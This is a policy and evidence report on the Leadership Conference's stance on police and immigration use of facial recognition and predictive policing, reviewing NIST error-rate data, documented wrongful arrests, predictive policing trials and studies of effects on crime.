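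OMB replaced its guidance in April 2025. The new version still requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects and monitor them, but it dropped the separate duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. The other main documents were already weaker because the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was never binding and the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary.

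The 2024 safeguards were easier to achieve than a ban because they did not need Congress, but that also meant a new president could remove them quickly.

### Immigration enforcement

Since then, the organisation's most specific demands have been about two Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), rather than city police.

In November 2025 the Leadership Conference and 24 other groups wrote to the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) privacy chief about Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets ICE agents scan a stranger's face in the street. In the letter, which EPIC (2025) published, the groups called on ICE to immediately stop using facial recognition in the field. ICE agents could reportedly treat a match as conclusive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. Under a 2023 DHS directive, a match could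 not be the sole basis for enforcement, and the groups asked whether the directive was still in force. They also objected that DHS could keep photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

The groups wrote that this use would be just as disturbing if the software were completely accurate, because an agent could use a scan to pull up records of a person's vehicles, addresses and phone numbers. This was the same argument made in 2021, although the demand was now for one agency to stop using the software in one setting.

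On 2 February 2026, after federal agents had killed people in Minneapolis, the Leadership Conference (2026) and 20 of its member groups asked Congress to take back unspent enforcement money and "curtail surveillance abuses", naming facial recognition and other biometric tools. Ten days later it sent a Senate committee a more detailed list. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee* (2026), it and its allies asked senators to:

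- give ICE and CBP no more money
- stop both agencies from using tax, health, Social Security or purchased data to track people
- set strict limits on bulk biometric surveillance, with public audits of accuracy
- prohibit body cameras in immigration enforcement unless the rules include an absolute ban on facial recognition analysis of the footage
- scale back the programme that takes biometric records of noncitizens entering and leaving the country
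- create an independent body able to investigate misuse and punish it.

The groups asked here for an outright ban on facial recognition only in body cameras. For other biometric tools they asked for strict limits, which is milder than the November demand that ICE stop scanning faces in the field. They also said bluntly that transparency was not enough without binding restrictions and penalties. Wiley's 2021 plan for a commission with power over the police rested on a similar idea.

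Wiley herself signed the next letter, dated 18 March, in which the Leadership Conference (2026) repeated its immigration demands to Congress. This shorter version includes the demand on surveillance abuses but does not mention facial recognition. Her signature shows that she supports limits on surveillance by immigration agents, but it is little evidence of what she would ask of a local police department.

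The organisation later campaigned to limit surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter on FISA to Congressional Leadership* cites a new CBP contract with Clearview AI, though the organisation and its allies did not ask Congress to cancel it. They wanted agencies to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages and to stop buying data they could not otherwise lawfully obtain.

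Some of what the organisation publishes on this subject does not state its own position. For example, *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues (2026), includes a piece on ICE and mass surveillance by John C. Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology published the collection with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own.

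### State laws and a federal AI law

In 2021 the coalition asked Congress not to override state and local bans on facial recognition. Four years later the House passed a bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In a letter of 12 June 2025, the Leadership Conference and more than 50 other groups warned senators that the bill could block laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing of facial recognition or set accuracy standards for it. The groups did not mention the city bans, although the bill was arguably broad enough to threaten those too.

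When two senators offered a revised version, the Leadership Conference also opposed it and said it would count the vote in its ratings of senators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the measure. By September, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) was arguing against similar proposals at a House hearing.

President Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. Wiley responded in her own name in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. She said civil rights advocates could never support a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". Her examples were housing, health care and jobs. She also dismissed the order's exceptions as hollow, but one would probably protect many of the limits states put on their police forces, because the order's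 planned national law would not override states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI. EPIC was still opposing federal attempts to override the states in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The Leadership Conference wants a federal AI law, provided it leaves state protections in place. In July 2026 the Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies asked a commission of House Democrats for mandatory bias tests, independent audits, limits on the collection and storage of personal data, and a right for individuals to sue. They also wanted companies that build or use AI to be liable for disparate impact, so that victims would not have to prove deliberate discrimination.

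This letter uses police technology only as an illustration, citing facial recognition trained mostly on white faces and the feedback loop in predictive policing. The groups' list of fields for independent audits includes housing, credit, health care and public benefits, but not policing. They also did not repeat the call for a ban or moratorium on facial recognition.

This does not mean the organisation has dropped that call, since the commission's subject was AI and the economy, and coalitions tend to ask each audience for what it might deliver. Still, the organisation has given local police less attention lately. None of the 2025 and 2026 items listed on the web page of the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* has a title about them. The Center's main practical guide from the period is for companies that build, buy or invest in AI, although *New Framework from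 the Center for Civil Rights and Technology Ensures AI* (2025) does name law enforcement among the fields where errors are most serious. The documents of 2021 and 2024 are still the most informative about what the organisation expects from police.

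## Does the evidence support the objections?

Most facial recognition software does produce more false matches for some groups than for others, and the gaps are often large. The evidence on predictive policing is mixed. Forecasts can reproduce bias in police records, but a field experiment in Los Angeles found no added racial disparity in arrests. The claim that these tools do not make communities safer is the weakest of the common objections, although the research against it is inconclusive.

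### False matches by group

When Wiley wrote in 2021 that studies had shown the tools to be racist, the best evidence on facial recognition came from tests published in December 2019 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency. NIST had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, and reported that most of them performed differently across demographic groups. Grother (2026) said in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's testing, that false matches had been more common in these tests for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young.

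However, NIST noted in a summary of its results, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. Wiley's claim was therefore fair about the field as a whole, but not about every product.

NIST has continued testing. It compares good frontal photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's minimum similarity score for a match so that about three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then measures how much each group's false match rate differs from that overall rate.

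The gaps in the March 2025 results were still wide. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, among the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. They were 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The top algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Grother showed a similar pattern in a different algorithm, with false match rates of one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

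These ratios are probably less precise than they look. Region of birth is a rough substitute for race, and results for people born in Nigeria may not apply to Black Americans. The narrowest groups have the fewest photographs, so their rates are noisy. A correct match can also look false if a visa photograph has the wrong name attached. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a facial recognition company, has an obvious interest in a low figure, but even he told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5.

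NIST's figures may also overstate how well the software performs, because its demographic tests do not use the blurry security-camera stills that detectives often have. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that the demographic gaps grow as photographs get harder to match, but researchers lack a large collection of poor-quality images of known people with which to measure this properly.

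The overall accuracy of facial recognition has improved greatly. In one NIST test, the best system searched 1.6 million arrest photographs and returned a wrong person in about one search in 300, while missing the right person about once in 2,000. Better software reduces the number of people harmed even if the ratio of error rates between groups stays the same. This accuracy may be good enough for unlocking a phone, but it is less reassuring when a mistake can put someone in jail.

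### Ten wrong matches in a million

Even a low false-match rate can produce a list of innocent people, because each search makes so many comparisons. If police search one million photographs, none of which shows the suspect, and the software falsely matches one pair of faces in 100,000, the expected number of wrong matches is ten.

If the false-match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* photographs, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. In this example the chance is over 99.99%. If police raised the minimum similarity score enough to cut the false-match rate to one in 100 million, only about one search in a hundred would return a wrong person. The formula does not fit every product, because some algorithms keep their error rate roughly constant as the database grows.

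Grother used the same arithmetic to show how a group's false-match rate and its number of photographs combine. In the example, a database holds 20,000 photographs of one group and 80,000 of another. The false-match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group and one in 10 million within the larger, with no false matches between groups. If police run 1,000 searches for people from each group, they should expect 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger. Doubling the smaller group's photographs would double its false matches to 400. This is why it matters that Black people are overrepresented in databases of arrest photographs.

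Many investigators don't set a minimum score. They ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the top eight. The search returns that many even if the suspect isn't in the database, and then only the person who reviews the list can prevent a mistake.

### Robert Williams and the known wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for nearly 30 hours. Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which matched it to his old driver's licence photo.

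Officers showed Robert Williams the still the next morning. He held it beside his face and told them he hoped they did not think all Black men looked alike. In *Testimony of Robert Williams*, Williams (2021) told a House subcommittee that one officer then remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. They sent him back to his cell anyway and released him that evening. Williams said he "got lucky, if you can call it that," because he would not have known about the software if the officers had not let it slip.

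*Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated* (Sanford, 2024) reports that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, knew of seven cases of misidentification by February 2024. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) gives the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) list of 14 wrongful arrests as of about April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists counted "at least nine" as of March 2026, so specialists do not agree on a total.

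The ACLU's list is out of date. It does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The list also seems to omit a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, whose case Payne reported in September in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). These cases bring the known total to at least 15 and probably 16.

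The real number is almost certainly higher, because police and prosecutors often do not disclose that they used the software, and a case can stay hidden for years. Police detained Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, in Oklahoma in June 2021 on warrants for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail. The Maryland detectives had not told the court about the facial recognition match when they applied for a warrant, and the ACLU publicised her case only about five years later.

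It is harder to say how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. The sixteen known cases are few compared with the thousands of searches the NYPD alone has run, but nobody has checked how many of the other arrests were mistakes. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. This could be because the software makes more errors on Black faces or because police search for Black suspects more often, and the list isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

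### Does predictive policing repeat past bias?

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences. Police record 20 in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because more officers already work in the second. Software that has only the records will rate the second district as twice as dangerous. A commander who follows that forecast will send ten of 30 patrols to the first district and 20 to the second, although both have the same amount of crime.

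If each patrol records two offences, next year's figures will again be 20 and 40, so the bias repeats without growing. If the commander instead sends all 30 patrols to the top-ranked district, police will record 60 offences there and none in the other. But if victims report most of the offences, as they often do with burglary, moving patrols will change the records much less. The objection is therefore stronger for drug offences, which police mostly discover on their own, than for burglary.

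In the best field test, Mohler and colleagues (*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, 2015) gave officers in three Los Angeles police divisions patrol maps made by either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random. Across this trial and a similar one in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, which sold this kind of software.

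In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same experiment to look for racial bias. Each racial and ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's patrols and the analysts'. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but the arrest rate was no higher after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

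This is good evidence against the claim that forecasting software always makes disparities worse, but weaker evidence that the software is fair. The analysts, like the software, relied on police records, so both sets of maps could have been equally biased. The study counted arrests but not stops or searches that ended without one, and the trial was too short to reveal a feedback loop that builds over years.

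In 2012 Chicago police began using a "heat list" of people whom software rated as likely to commit or suffer violence. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) reports that the city ended the programme in 2019 after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. This failure does not show that forecasts about places fail too, since a risk score, unlike a patrol map, applies to a person wherever they go.

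Ziosi and Pruss also describe a later study of Chicago that found a different kind of bias. University of Chicago researchers built a model to forecast crime from public records and modelled arrests separately. When crime rose in wealthier areas, so did arrests. In poor areas, arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The researchers thought police with limited resources were prioritising wealthier neighbourhoods, and they suggested moving patrols according to need.

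That pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in the two-district example, because the poor areas get too little police response rather than too much. It concerns wealth rather than race, and the model revealed the bias in police work but did not cause it. No police force was using the tool when Ziosi and Pruss wrote. Some community groups would still object to sending more patrols to correct such an imbalance, because they see policing itself as the problem.

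### Do the tools make communities safer?

Police have a strong argument for facial recognition when a camera has recorded a crime and nobody can name the person. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the NYPD made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of use. London's Metropolitan Police credited searches using mounted cameras with 100 arrests, including that of a kidnapping suspect.

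The case for using the software to find victims is even stronger. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US has used it to identify victims of sex trafficking. A wrong match can still waste time or upset a family, but it is much less likely to put an innocent person in jail.

Arrest totals are weaker evidence than they seem because they don't show how many of those arrested were guilty, or how many cases detectives would have solved without the software. Still, some of these leads probably helped, and critics who claim that the technology has no safety value need to explain the cases in which it helped find missing children.

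Police also argue that a person checks every match. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, advises local forces to treat results only as leads. It also recommends reviewing the top candidates by hand before focusing on one, setting a minimum similarity score, training users and keeping logs. A force that followed all this advice would probably avoid many of the known mistakes.

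However, human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Software is now often better than people at comparing strangers' faces, and it tends to err on the hardest pairs, so the reviewer may be unable to correct its mistakes. Asking a witness may not help either. The software finds someone who resembles the suspect, police put that person's photograph in a line-up with photographs of people who look less similar, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

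Officers have also ignored plain differences between suspects and the people they arrested. Trevis Williams, whom the NYPD arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Some of this is a failure to follow the rules. In the Kentucky case, the department's policy treated a match as a lead only, according to Osorio's lawsuit. The judge let the suit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". British police inspectors found that month that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026),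 which summarises a Guardian story. The inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on matches in only a small number of cases.

Requiring independent evidence is a better safeguard than having someone check the same face again. The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. Either rule would force detectives to check, for example, whether the suspect was in the state where the crime happened at the time, which could have cleared Kimberlee Williams.

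There is little research on whether facial recognition reduces crime. In 2023 the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson, a former acting police captain, told Capital B that there was not enough to show "any public safety value, scientifically". Johnson had co-written a 2022 study that compared US police agencies and linked facial recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests.

Johnson's next study, *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable. It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities adopted facial recognition at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in crime after one city adopted it with the change over the same years in cities that had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and the falls were larger in cities that adopted early.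 The researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for these offences, though the earlier finding may still hold for lesser ones.

Neither study can prove causation, because police departments choose when to buy the software, and a city that buys it may also be hiring detectives or installing cameras that year. The 2024 study controls for lasting differences between cities, but not for other changes made at the same time. Knowing that a department has the software also reveals little about how often its detectives use it. The results are strong enough to reject a confident claim that facial recognition does nothing for safety, but too weak for police to promise that it will reduce violence.

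### Cameras and databases in one system

Police increasingly combine tools that public debate usually treats separately, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. Hundreds of US departments have a real-time crime centre, a control room that gathers information from across a city, and many now run it with AI software. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes Fusus, a leading product from Axon, which brings together police body cameras, dashboard cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors, licence plate readers and surveillance cameras, including those that businesses choose to share. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says more than twice as many do now.

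Officers like it because it saves time. A captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that analysts might otherwise have to open 40 systems. In Greenville County, South Carolina, officers combined camera footage with license plate data to find a man who had shot a police officer and fled.

The objection about false matches applies to only part of this surveillance. Police can follow a car across a city by its number plate without scanning a face, so a ban on facial recognition would leave most of the system in place. The objection about biased data applies better, because cameras and gunshot detectors record more in the neighbourhoods where police install them. Of the three objections, the Leadership Conference's concern about constant tracking applies best.

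Combining data could prevent some wrongful arrests. If police have a doubtful match, plate records or other footage might show that the person was somewhere else. But combining data can also make a mistake worse, because an officer who starts with the wrong name can quickly collect a lot of information about an innocent person, some of which may look suspicious.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told NPR that surveillance such as following someone or watching a house used to require time and staff, which limited how much of it police could do. A deputy director in the Montgomery County, Maryland, police replied that officers look only at people who are committing crimes. That can't be quite right, since a camera network records everyone who passes and police often do not know in advance who has committed a crime.

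Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, suggested regular audits, limits on how long police keep the data, and restrictions near places such as abortion clinics and immigration courts. These rules, unlike a ban on one kind of software, would still apply when a department replaced its cameras or added a new database.
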